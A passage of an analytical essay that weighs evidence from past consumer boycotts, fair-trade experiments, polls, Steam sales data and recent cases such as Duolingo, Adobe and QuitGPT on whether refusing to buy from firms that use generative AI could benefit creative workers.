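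Business customers can withhold much more. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000. If 240 of them left, they could withhold as much as 100,000 ordinary subscribers. The article also reports that Claude costs an average of just under $75 a month for an office worker who uses it for tasks other than coding. An employee who persuaded a firm not to buy it for 500 such workers would deny the developer nearly $450,000 a year, about as much as 1,875 people cancelling personal subscriptions. A librarian or an art director with a say over contracts may therefore have far more influence at work than as a private customer.

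A refusal can also spread to other people. McMullen and Halteman note that shoppers copy one another and shops stock more vegetarian food as more people ask for it, which makes it easier for the next person to give up meat. If every two cancelled subscriptions prompted one more, on average, one cancellation would eventually become two (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). That would double the $240 to $480, which is still negligible to Anthropic.

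The former subscriber can be much surer of the effect if she spends the money on the people she wants to help. If she spent an extra $240 on commissions from an illustrator who earns $24,000 a year, the illustrator's income would rise by 1 per cent, whether or not anyone else did the same.

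## What earlier consumer boycotts did to firms and workers

Earlier boycotts give some idea of whether a publisher would change its policy after losing 10,000 sales, and whether illustrators would be better off if it did. Researchers have measured how boycotts affected sales, how often firms gave in and, much less often, what happened to the workers.

### Goya, Bud Light and cottage cheese

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American company that sells Latino food, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a buycott, a campaign to buy Goya's products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that the boycott got far more attention on social media and in the press than the buycott, but Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent, and by 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties.

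The increase disappeared within three weeks. First-time buyers had accounted for 16.9 per cent of sales, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), but they did not keep buying the brand. INFORMS's *Political controversy triggered by Goya CEO's Political Statements in 2020 Sheds Light* reports that the boycott slightly reduced sales in heavily Democratic counties, and SciTechDaily adds that this lasted up to eight weeks. But Latino shoppers, Goya's main customers, did not buy significantly less. A boycott poses little threat to a firm if its regular customers ignore it.

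Bud Light lost regular customers after conservatives called for a boycott in April 2023 over a social media post it made with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. By mid-May weekly sales were nearly 25 per cent lower than a year earlier, although experts had told ABC News that the boycott would probably fade with little consequence for the brewer, since most such calls fail. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024), an article in Harvard Business Review, puts the fall at 28 per cent over the first three months, with larger losses in Republican counties. It attributes a further decline to shops and distributors, which probably gave the beer less shelf space once sales fell.

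Beer drinkers could easily switch to other beers. The company also failed to attract a buycott. ABC News reports that its first response struck some LGBTQ advocates as conciliatory towards the boycotters, and this angered people on the left as well. The boycott did exceptional damage to sales, but it is less clear what it won. No organisation had set a demand that the brewer could meet to get its customers back.

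In 2011, Israeli consumers boycotted cottage cheese, a staple food whose price had risen by 43 per cent since the government stopped controlling it in 2006. A Facebook event made a very clear demand, a cut from about 7 shekels a tub to 5, and more than 105,000 people joined within about two weeks. Using daily records from 1,127 shops, *Consumers' activism* (Hendel, Lach and Spiegel, 2017) found that the average price fell by 24 per cent in two days, to around 5.50 shekels. It was still at that level more than six years later.

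The boycott reduced sales by more than the slight fall in the number of tubs sold, because shoppers would normally have bought about 30 per cent more at the lower price. The price cut alone would therefore have left revenue almost unchanged (0.76 × 1.3 = 0.99), but with the boycott revenue fell by roughly a quarter. After about six weeks, people were again buying as much as the researchers would expect at the new price.

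Prices stayed low partly because shoppers had become more willing to switch brands. That explains only some of the fall, and Hendel and colleagues suggest that the dairies also feared new price controls. The government had appointed a committee on food prices within two weeks of the first call to boycott. The researchers estimate that fear of a public backlash made firms set prices as if each tub cost 18 per cent less to produce than it did.

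The large supermarkets were the first to cut prices. Tnuva, the biggest dairy, initially refused to lower its own without help from farmers, shops and the government. Three new Facebook groups then called for a boycott of all Tnuva products, and the company reduced its wholesale price. So customers put pressure on a supplier as well as on the shops, but they could see Tnuva's name on the tub and knew what else it sold.

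### How often firms gave way

Brayden King, who studies social movements and business at Northwestern University, collected data on boycotts launched in the United States between 1990 and 2005. His sample contained 133 boycotts of 177 firms, and about a quarter won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management. King (2011) notes in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* that the most common grievances were religious and only 10 per cent concerned labour. The sample therefore included only about a dozen labour boycotts, too few to show that labour boycotts succeed a quarter of the time.

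A concession can also be small. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called for a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would spend 35 per cent more with minority-owned businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement is much easier than changing how a company makes its products.

Other firms respond without conceding anything. Burger King, facing a boycott by a Christian group over the television programmes it sponsored, bought newspaper advertisements declaring support for traditional values. McDonnell and King, who studied 221 boycotts, describe how firms protect their image by publicising good works unrelated to the complaint. A publisher criticised for using AI-generated covers might likewise announce a prize for young artists while continuing to use the image generator.

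Publicity seems to matter more than lost sales. Share prices of the firms in King's sample fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after a boycott was announced, and by another 0.7 per cent for each later day of national press coverage. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that firms were more likely to concede when the press covered the boycott heavily, especially if their reputation had recently declined. According to BYU News, an earlier study by King and Sarah Soule also found that protests did more damage to share prices when they got more space in newspapers, but that larger protests did no more damage than smaller ones, and boycotts no more than other kinds of protest.

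Share prices are only a rough guide, because they reflect what investors expect, not what customers do. Hendel and colleagues describe the results of earlier stock-market studies as mixed. King has also suggested that publicity may be becoming less effective. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that, with so many campaigns now competing for attention, a firm might do better to wait for the next controversy.

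### Why the success rate is probably too high

King drew his sample of boycotts from five national newspapers, which don't report most calls to boycott. If the papers covered one call in ten, and only 2 per cent of the others succeeded, there would have been 1,330 boycotts in all, with about 33 successes among the 133 covered and 24 among the rest. The true success rate would then be just over 4 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an organiser with no press coverage shouldn't expect a one-in-four chance of success.

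Press coverage may also be partly a result of success. Journalists are more likely to write about a boycott that seems to be working, and a company's surrender is itself news. Among the boycotts that were covered, people then remember the successful ones better, so they cite the California grape boycott much more often than the many campaigns that achieved nothing.

The effect of a boycott is also hard to isolate because targeted firms are often changing for other reasons. A company whose sales are already falling may drop an unpopular policy to save money, and campaigners may choose that company because it looks weak. The boycott then gets credit for a change that was coming anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing targeted firms with similar ones that nobody boycotted, but famous companies seldom have a close match.

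### Wages and jobs in targeted factories

The best study of how such campaigns affect workers covers Indonesia. In the 1990s activists accused Nike, Reebok and Adidas of selling shoes and clothes made in sweatshops there. The activists combined press investigations, student campaigns and calls to boycott, so the results can't isolate the effect of refusing to buy. Indonesia's minimum wage also more than doubled in real terms over the same period, partly because of pressure from the US government.

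Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, used a compulsory government survey of manufacturers to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the minimum wage. The minimum wage applied everywhere, but activists concentrated on certain districts where factories made textiles, clothing and shoes for the big brands. Between 1990 and 1996, unskilled workers' real wages rose by 20 to 25 per cent more at exporting and foreign-owned factories in those districts than at similar factories elsewhere. Skilled workers, whom the campaigns did not target, got no such increase, which makes it more likely that the campaigns caused the difference.

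Harrison and Scorse found no significant overall job loss from the campaigns, though they estimate that the higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. The average exporting factory in these industries grew from 404 production workers to 766. But world demand for its products was rising quickly, and the same campaign might have reduced employment in a shrinking industry.

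Some workers probably lost their jobs. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier version of the research, found that targeted factories were more likely to close, although hiring at the surviving factories made up for the job losses. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), found that profits and investment fell and that smaller factories were more likely to close. Workers who lost their jobs at small factories may not have been among those the larger factories hired.

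The brands could afford to pay more. Factory labour accounted for about 4 per cent of the price of a $90 Nike shoe, so doubling wages would have added only about $3.60. Nike's share of the world footwear market grew by almost half during the 1990s. Harrison and Scorse warn that similar campaigns may fail in industries with thin profit margins and no famous brands. Workers' gains may also have been temporary, because Nike had begun moving production to other low-wage countries.

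The evidence from Bangladesh is less encouraging. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Activists pressed Western brands to enforce safety standards, and the brands set up two inspection agreements. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the country's garment industry had 33.3 per cent fewer factories by 2016 and 28.3 per cent fewer jobs by 2017 than it would have had otherwise.

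That would be a very large loss in a country where garment work is a common way out of extreme poverty. But the estimate covers everything that followed the disaster, and some buyers might have left Bangladesh even if nobody had campaigned. Some of the factories that closed may also have put their workers' lives at risk. Campaigners could reasonably accept some closures in return for fewer deaths, though the workers who would lose their jobs ought to have a say in that choice.

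### The California grape boycott

California's grape pickers had a say in the grape boycott because their own union ran it. Filipino farm workers around the town of Delano went on strike in September 1965, and a mostly Mexican American union led by Cesar Chavez soon joined them. The growers brought in other workers. The strikers could not stop the harvest, so they asked shoppers in distant cities not to buy the grapes.

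The union first boycotted individual companies. When it targeted Giumarra, the largest grower of table grapes, the company shipped its fruit under other growers' labels, so shoppers could no longer tell which grapes to avoid. In 1968 the union extended the boycott to all California table grapes. Farm workers fall outside the National Labor Relations Act, so its restrictions on secondary boycotts did not apply to them. The Defense Department bought more grapes for the armed forces, which made up for some of the lost sales.

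In the spring of 1970 a few grape growers signed contracts with the union and could then put its black eagle on their boxes. Shoppers who had been boycotting grapes could now buy these. The Delano growers signed in July, nearly five years after the strike began. The contracts raised pay, required the growers to contribute to a health fund and restricted pesticide use.

The strike, church support and national politics all played a part in this, so it is impossible to say how much the boycott achieved. But the strike alone had failed to win these contracts, so the boycott probably made a real difference. Unlike the Bud Light boycotters, the union could offer a written agreement and call off the boycott when the growers signed.

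The contracts the boycott won lasted only three years. When they ran out in 1973, most of the growers signed with a rival union, the Teamsters, and Chavez's union lost most of its members under contract. It went back to striking and boycotting, and farm workers gained a lasting right only in 1975, when California passed a law that let them choose their union by vote.

### Paying more for better conditions

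Treating workers better often costs more, and most customers say in surveys that they would pay for it. More than three-quarters of American coffee buyers surveyed in 2006 said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair-trade coffee, which guarantees farmers a minimum price. People like to give answers that make them look good when they don't have to spend any money, so an experiment in a real shop is better evidence.

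Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, ran an experiment in 26 American supermarkets in 2008 and 2009. They labelled the two best-selling bulk coffees with either a Fair Trade label or a similar but meaningless one, which controlled for the possibility that shoppers notice anything with a label. Sales were almost 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label.

The researchers then raised the prices. Sales of the more expensive coffee held fairly steady after an 8 per cent increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 per cent after a 9 per cent increase, as shoppers switched to cheap coffee without the label. Revenue from the cheaper labelled coffee would have fallen by about 24 per cent (1.09 × 0.70 = 0.76). Some customers will pay more for better conditions, but a seller who assumes that all of them will can lose a lot of money.

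In an earlier experiment with a more favourable result, Hiscox added a label about fair labour standards to goods in a New York shop, and sales rose by about 10 per cent. When the price went up too, sales rose by 16 to 33 per cent. Hainmueller and colleagues, who include Hiscox, criticise that experiment because it couldn't separate the effect of the label from differences between the products or changes over time, so the supermarket experiment deserves more weight.

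Shoppers can't tell from the coffee whether the farmer got a fair price, so they rely on an organisation that inspects farms and checks contracts. A label about training data would need someone to make similar checks at AI developers. A publisher could support a promise that a person painted a cover by producing the sketches, but it would find it much harder to vouch for the billions of pictures used to train an image generator.

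### Exceptions for Amazon

Even committed boycotters make exceptions. *Out of Site* (Li, Alarcon and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser extension built to help people keep to a boycott. It hid or marked search results for targeted firms and could block their websites. The researchers tested it with supporters of two campaigns, one against companies with business ties to Donald Trump and one against products tested on animals. The first trial had 42 users and the second had 45, including 26 from the first.

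The extension also let users exempt a company from the boycott. Across the two trials, 17 of the 61 participants (about 28 per cent) did so, and 16 of them exempted Amazon. Someone who removed the extension complained that they could not use the normal sites when they needed to shop online. One user wanted a weaker setting for times when only one company on Amazon made a product, or "if you just need to get some Papa John's for whatever reason".

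The trials were small and short, and the researchers recorded visits to websites but not purchases. The participants were also unusually keen. Nearly all those who answered a survey already considered companies' ethics when shopping, so ordinary customers would probably make more exceptions than they did. The researchers forgot to include some of Amazon's subsidiaries, such as Goodreads, in the first version, which suggests that shoppers will struggle to remember which firms use which AI models.

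Exceptions weaken a boycott most when all its supporters exempt the same company. If a campaign targets 30 firms and its supporters can't do without one of them, the boycott may barely affect that firm.

### What accompanied success

Hendel and colleagues cite four conditions for a successful boycott from the management scholar Daniel Diermeier. Customers must care strongly about the issue, joining must demand little of them, the issue must be easy to understand, and the mass media must cover it widely. The cases suggest others, such as a target that can afford to give way and an organisation that can make an agreement with it. These conditions accompanied success, but few studies have compared successful boycotts with otherwise similar failures, so some may have made no difference.

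The features of earlier boycotts don't all carry over to a boycott of a firm that uses AI when the complaint is about how its supplier trained the model. Strong feeling and publicity carry over fairly well, because it is easy to explain that a developer took books from a pirate site. The boycotted firm's connection to this is harder to explain, especially when customers can't see where the firm used AI.

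Readers can easily join a boycott of one publisher if they can buy another novel instead. Joining is harder if other publishers also use AI without disclosing it, because readers can't tell which novels to avoid, just as shoppers couldn't identify Giumarra's grapes when they were sold under other growers' labels. The grape union responded by boycotting the whole crop. Readers would have to give up far more in a boycott of all new novels, which would also punish publishers that had never used an image generator.

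The biggest difference between these boycotts is whether the firm can fix what consumers object to. Tnuva could lower its own price, but French winemakers could not reverse the government decisions that led consumers in several countries to boycott their wine. A game studio that uses generative AI is in between, since it can't undo the model's training but can stop using the model.

A boycott can make firms cut ties with the real target. In 2018 student protesters called on companies to end discounts for members of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. The companies had sold nothing to the association, as Good Authority points out, and they risked annoying its 5 million members, but several soon ended the discounts. This quick success did not require the association to change its policies. Similarly, a studio could stop using an LLM without any novelist being paid.

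Nike seems a closer parallel, because it too was buying from suppliers that treated people badly. But the factories depended heavily on Nike's orders, so it could insist on better wages. A studio with 30 programmers might spend $36,000 a year on its LLM, about one dollar in every 1.9 million that Anthropic takes in. The developer could safely ignore that studio's request to pay authors, and even a few hundred such studios would have little influence.

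Some of the boycotters' demands would cost firms little to meet, which helps the boycotters. If a publisher pays an illustrator $1,500 for the cover of a novel that sells 4,000 copies, the cover costs 38 cents a copy, or about 2 per cent of an $18 price. A studio that gave up $1 million of savings from AI on a game selling 500,000 copies at $40 would lose $2 a copy, or 5 per cent. Both shares are close to what doubling factory wages would have cost Nike. A small studio with thin margins might still be unable to absorb the loss, and might cut jobs elsewhere.

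If the illustrators or programmers at such a firm had a union, they could do much as the grape pickers did and sign an agreement on how the firm uses AI. They could not settle payment for training data that way, because the AI developer would also have to sign.

The threat of regulation, which seems to have kept Israeli cheese cheap, would also fall mainly on the developer. A publisher that uses an image generator has less reason to fear a law on training data, because the developer would have to comply and the publisher would only face a higher price. The publisher may even want such a law, because developers would have to license the books it owns.

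## How customers have reacted to firms' use of AI

About half of Americans say in polls that they would rather buy from firms that don't use generative AI in what they show customers. But in an experiment with real money at stake, people who said they valued human writing more than AI writing offered about as much for a story whether they thought a person or ChatGPT had written it. On Steam, the largest shop for PC games, games that disclose AI use sell markedly worse than similar games that don't, though it is unclear how much of the gap comes from players' objections to AI.

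### What people tell pollsters

Gartner (2026), which advises businesses on technology and marketing, surveyed 1,539 American consumers in October 2025. Half said they would prefer to do business with brands that avoid generative AI in advertising and other content for customers.

Customers' opinions depend on what the AI does. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports a 2026 survey, run with Bentley University, in which 49 per cent of Americans took a negative view of firms that make advertisements with AI and 19 per cent a positive one. But three-quarters found it acceptable for staff to use AI for brainstorming or early drafts if the firm discloses it, and 53 per cent accepted it for the finished text, images or video. Sixty-two per cent rejected using AI to create people or voices. Their objection resembles performers' complaint about digital copies,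 although some respondents may simply dislike being fooled.

Gamers who answer surveys are more hostile. Quantic Foundry (2025), a company that researches players' tastes, questioned 1,799 of them in late 2025 and found that 85 per cent disliked the use of generative AI in games, and 63 per cent chose the most negative answer. They objected most to AI art, music and writing, while half were positive or neutral about AI that adjusts a game's difficulty. The respondents had come to the company's website for a profile of their gaming tastes and then volunteered to answer more questions, so they are probably keener on games than most people who buy them.

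Answers like these overstate what people will do. Gartner's question did not mention price, so respondents could prefer the brand without AI without giving anything up. In a shop, that brand might be more expensive or worse. The question also reminded respondents of AI, whereas someone buying toothpaste may never think about how the company made its advertisements. Respondents may also have wanted to look good, as in the surveys about fair-trade coffee.

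Answers also depend on exactly what people are asked. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) put a similar question to people who had just named a price for a particular story, and only 36.6 per cent said they would have paid more for a human author. The samples differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that some of the enthusiasm for paying more fades when people consider a specific product and price.

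Even if respondents meant what they said, the polls give little evidence of whether they care about workers. Someone who avoids brands that use AI may find the pictures ugly and have no opinion on who was paid for the training data.

### Changing only the label

Researchers can get closer to measuring behaviour by showing everyone the same work and changing only who they say made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many such experiments. People who believed that a machine had made a painting liked it less and thought it less beautiful, less profound and worth less. This happened even when they said they couldn't tell AI pictures from human ones. Experiments with music and news headlines produced similar results.

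Most of these experiments asked participants for their opinions but did not charge them anything. Abel and Johnson asked for opinions and also charged participants. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans online and gave them a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the American writer Jason Brown. Half the participants learned that GPT-4 had written it, and the rest believed that Brown had.

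The story broke off partway through. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. The researchers had explained that they would draw an amount of money or typing time at random, and that anyone who had offered at least that much would give up the drawn amount and read on. Under this rule, nobody gains by exaggerating. The researchers drew one minute of typing, so reading the ending took work rather than money, but participants did not know this when they made their offers.

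The AI label lowered people's opinion of the story by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person). It had no detectable effect on what they would pay, with offers averaging about 18 cents and differing by only 0.2 cents between the two groups. Participants who said they placed more value on human writing marked the AI-labelled story down further, by half a standard deviation, but the label had no detectable effect on their offers either.

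This is good evidence against a large effect, though not against a small one. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. A fall of 0.28 in the ratings would therefore correspond to offers about 1.3 cents lower (0.28 × 4.8), or roughly 7 per cent, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Participants had also read half the story before they named a price, whereas a bookshop customer can put the book back as soon as she sees the label. Participants also decided in private, while some people who refuse AI products want others to notice.

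Nearly two-thirds of those who said they would pay more for human writing, or about 23 per cent of the whole sample, gave writers' livelihoods as a reason. But the researchers did not offer to pass the money to any writer, so participants who wanted to support authors had no particular reason to bid more for a human story. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people would pay to help writers, though it is a fair test of whether they enjoy human writing enough to pay for it.

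### Varying whether the maker gets paid

*Creative destruction* (2026) uses a method that can separate the two motives. The study set up a market of 1,188 small games, some designed by people working with an AI and some by an AI alone. Professional designers made 503 of them. Each consumer said how much four of the games were worth to them.

The researchers divided the consumers into three groups. They told the first group only that some of the games had human designers and others did not. They told the second which games had human designers, and that each designer would receive a bonus equal to whatever the consumer said the game was worth. The third group also knew which games had human designers, but was told that its answers would not affect the bonuses because an earlier consumer's answers had already set them. The researchers did pay the designers these bonuses.

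Because the games and labels are the same, if the second group values human-designed games more highly than the third group does, the likely reason is that they want the designer to be paid. If the third group also prefers human-designed games to equally good AI ones, that preference must have another cause, such as liking human work for its own sake.

Even this design concerns the pay of the person who used an AI to make the product, whereas the complaint about unpaid training comes from the people whose work trained the model. To test concern for them, a researcher could offer customers the same picture for real money, telling some that the developer had paid the artists whose work trained the generator and others that it hadn't. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. It would not be hard to run, since CommonCanvas, a generator trained on openly licensed pictures, already exists.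 Without a study like this, a firm has no good way to estimate how much extra its customers would pay for properly licensed AI.

### Games that disclose AI

Since January 2024, Steam has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI, which makes it the best source of market data. Steam doesn't publish sales, so analysts usually estimate them by counting reviews and assuming that each one represents a fixed number of copies.

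The blogger fragwyz, in *Three years of AI on Steam*, checked all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026. By the end of that period, about one new game in three disclosed using AI. Games that did so were 55 per cent as likely as other games released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, which corresponds to about 3,000 sales. The ratio had not improved in two years.

Many of those games would have failed anyway. Steam is full of quickly made games that almost nobody buys, and image generators make them easier to produce. Among the AI games that failed, 72 per cent disclosed AI art, compared with 57 per cent of the successful ones. The typical disclosure for a failed game was only 13 words long.

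Burton (2025), of the market data company Game Oracle, counted the reviews that paid games received in their first month for an article in *AI in Games*. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* gives the results for 9,879 games released between January and October 2025. After Burton allowed for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, games that disclosed using AI had about 53 per cent fewer reviews. If a game without AI received 200 reviews, a similar game that disclosed AI would receive about 94, which at 30 sales per review means about 2,820 copies sold instead of 6,000.

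The penalty was larger for established developers, while for low-quality games AI made no difference. This fits the idea that customers punish firms for using AI, because low-quality games have few customers to lose. But Burton's figure also includes any harm that AI did to the game itself, and a player who dislikes a clumsy AI translation is not taking part in a boycott.

The developers may also differ in ways that Burton could not measure. To explain the whole result, such a difference would have to nearly triple the odds that a developer uses AI and also reduce reviews by 22 per cent. Those are large effects, but a small budget might come close to producing both. A developer who can't afford an illustrator has a good reason to use an image generator, and probably can't afford much publicity either. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* rightly cautions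 that the findings don't prove players are avoiding these games on purpose. The 53 per cent is best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of players' objections.

Some games have done very well despite using AI. PC Gamer mentions *The Finals*, which used it extensively, and *Crimson Desert*, which used AI-generated placeholder art and has sold millions of copies. By fragwyz's estimate, games that disclose AI use accounted for between 10 and 27 per cent of sales across late 2025 and 2026. That is below their share of releases, but sales could not have been that high if 85 per cent of customers refused to buy them.

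### What players write in reviews

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) used 508,192 player reviews to compare games that disclosed using generative AI with games known for procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or landscapes from rules a designer has written. Players recommended the AI games 68.4 per cent of the time and the others 86.3 per cent.

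Most of that gap comes from free games. Players recommended only half of the free AI games they reviewed. Among paid games, they recommended 78.9 per cent of those with AI and 86.9 per cent of those with procedural generation. That eight-point difference is not trivial, but procedurally generated games are a demanding comparison because players apply that tag themselves, often as praise.

Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, found that the median game with an AI disclosure had 85.9 per cent positive reviews, much like the rest of Steam. Both run companies that sell AI tools, so they have an interest in that result. It can still be consistent with Bazzaz and Cooper's result, because they pooled all the reviews instead of taking a median, so a few widely reviewed and unpopular games could lower the average.

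Only 4.7 per cent of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and half of those still recommended the game. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found AI-related words in negative reviews at a rate of 22 per cent for games with an AI disclosure and 17 per cent for games without one. The difference could be due to chance, since the second group had only 19 games. The list of AI-related words also included "lazy" and "soulless", which players used to describe bad games long before ChatGPT.

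Bazzaz and Cooper read 600 reviews that discussed AI and found that the most common complaint was carelessness. Players pointed to hands with extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody had checked. A smaller group rejected AI on principle. One wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." Some of these players advised others against the game even though they had enjoyed it, and others offered to change their review if the developer removed the AI. A few mentioned stolen training data.

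Those players come closer to a labour boycott than anyone else in the market data, but nobody can say how many there are, because the researchers deliberately chose more negative reviews than positive ones. Most had also acquired the game before reviewing it, so the developer already had their money unless they asked for a refund. They could still affect whether other people bought it.

### AI-made advertisements

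Customers' dislike of AI is less of a threat to advertisers when customers don't notice that AI was used. Researchers at Columbia Business School studied 4,633 advertisements from 202 brands, using a month of records in late 2023 from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites, according to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*. They compared AI-made and human-made advertisements that the same advertiser had run on the same day for the same campaign. The click-through rate was 0.76 per cent for the AI-made advertisements and 0.65 per cent for the human-made ones, according to MediaPost, but under the strictest controls the two did about equally well. The advertisements with the most clicks were AI-made ones that looked human-made.

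NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes how another team, from New York University and Emory University, compared advertisements by human experts with AI-modified versions of them and with wholly AI-made ones. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the wholly AI-made advertisements drew 19 per cent more clicks than the human ones, while AI changes to human designs didn't help. Labels disclosing the use of AI reduced clicks by about 31.5 per cent. If both effects applied to the same advertisement, a labelled AI advertisement would get about 18 per cent fewer clicks than a human one (1.19 × 0.685 = 0.815).

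People can click on an ad without spending any money, and neither study shows whether people objected on workers' behalf. But the results are relevant to what unions want, because an advertiser that can replace a photographer with AI without disclosing it or losing clicks has a strong incentive to do so. The labels that the TUC and MEAA are asking for would give customers a chance to react, and some advertisers might then decide that a photographer is worth the fee.

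### Three questions to ask of each case

In each controversy, it helps to ask separately whether customers left, whether the firm changed its conduct, and whether any worker gained pay, work or control. A firm that loses customers may not change its conduct, and any change it makes may not benefit workers.

| Case | Did customers leave? | Did the firm change? | Did workers gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
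| Duolingo, 2025 | Some, but total users kept growing | It softened its message and kept its AI | No known gain |
| Adobe, from 2024 | Some individuals; revenue kept growing | It clarified its terms and kept its AI | Some control over training |
| McDonald's Netherlands, 2025 | Unknown | It withdrew one advertisement | No known gain |
| Meta and Cara, 2024 | Artists joined a rival; unclear how many left | It continued training | A site with better protection |
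| OpenAI and QuitGPT, 2026 | Yes, for a while | It amended a military contract | No, and nobody had demanded it |

### Duolingo

In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, published a memo saying that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. MarTech's *6 brands taking a stand against AI content* notes that many users took this as a dismissal of human labour, especially because Duolingo had recently let contract translators go. Users criticised the company on social media for replacing workers, and some announced that they were deleting the app, but no organisation made demands of the company.

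Duolingo reported 46.6 million daily users in the first quarter of 2025, 47.7 million in the second and 50.5 million in the third, but year-on-year growth slowed from 49 per cent to 40 and then 36. Von Ahn told investors that his comments on AI were part of the reason that second-quarter growth came in towards the lower end of the company's forecast. Growth had begun to slow before the memo, so the backlash can't account for the whole slowdown. Each percentage point of growth represents about 340,000 daily users, less than 1 per cent of Duolingo's total.

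Within a month, von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI replacing what employees did and that the company was still hiring at the same speed. This may have reassured employees, but it did little for the contractors, whose work he had proposed in the memo to give to AI.

### Adobe

Photographers in dispute with Adobe are, unusually, both its customers and the workers with the complaint. A 2024 column in Amateur Photographer called for "a serious, co-ordinated, sustained photographer boycott" of the company, which makes Photoshop and Lightroom. The columnist objected that Adobe charges photographers for subscriptions and sells their clients a way to do without a photographer. In one advertisement, Adobe invited customers to "Skip the photoshoot". The American Society of Media Photographers had protested in an open letter that May, but the columnist saw no sign that Adobe had taken any notice.

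The columnist had cancelled a £9.98-a-month plan in late 2023 and paid a fee for leaving early. If 100,000 photographers cancelled the same plan, Adobe would lose about £12 million a year. That is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its revenue, which rose from $21.5 billion in its 2024 financial year to $23.8 billion in 2025. Those totals don't show how many photographers left, but they are enough to rule out losses large enough to worry the company.

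Adobe did make a concession, though before the column appeared and over a different complaint. In June 2024, users feared that its new terms of service would let it train AI on their files. Adobe said it had never done this and rewrote the terms to rule it out, except for pictures people submit for sale through Adobe Stock. Photographers who stayed therefore have a written assurance about their own files, but the change has not brought them more work from clients who can now generate pictures.

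### Withdrawn advertisements and an artists' exodus

Firms sometimes withdraw AI-made advertisements after complaints. In December 2025 McDonald's in the Netherlands pulled an AI-generated Christmas film within days of its release. Many viewers found it creepy and gloomy, and some also complained that it had replaced actors and crew. Any effect on sales would be very hard to detect, because the film ran so briefly and McDonald's doesn't report Dutch sales separately. Withdrawing the film would have created work only if the company then hired people to make another one. Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisement drew a similar reaction in 2024, and the company used AI again for its 2025 one.

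In 2024, after news spread that Meta was training AI on public Instagram posts, artists flocked to Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated art. It grew from 40,000 users to nearly a million within days, according to Merchant in *Excuse Me, Is There AI in That?*. The artists objected to training without consent, and they responded with something like a buycott. But artists can join Cara and keep the Instagram accounts where clients look for them, so the figure doesn't show how many left Meta. It also doesn't show how many still used Cara a year later. Meta continued the training, but the artists gained at least a little more control by joining a site whose founder wants to keep their images from AI developers by default.

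### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the largest campaign against an AI developer so far, had little to do with labour. It began in early 2026, and Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes it as a political and ethical protest. The Guardian's opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) urged readers to join, arguing that subscriptions were "bankrolling authoritarianism". The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

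Some users left. On the day after the announcement, the rate at which American users deleted the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from the previous day. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* adds that downloads fell by 13 per cent. However, deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and the rise in deletions may have started from a low base.

The campaign's own totals are harder to interpret. QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports 1.5 million pledges as of 5 March. Even if all 2.5 million had quit, they would have been fewer than 3 in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT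 uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* puts ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million after the protest began.

Growth elsewhere soon made up for any lasting damage from the departures, as OpenAI's consumer revenue rose by 20 per cent in July. The company did respond to the objections within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had rushed the Pentagon agreement, and OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans. Its own staff and civil-liberties groups had also objected, so customers were only partly responsible for the response.

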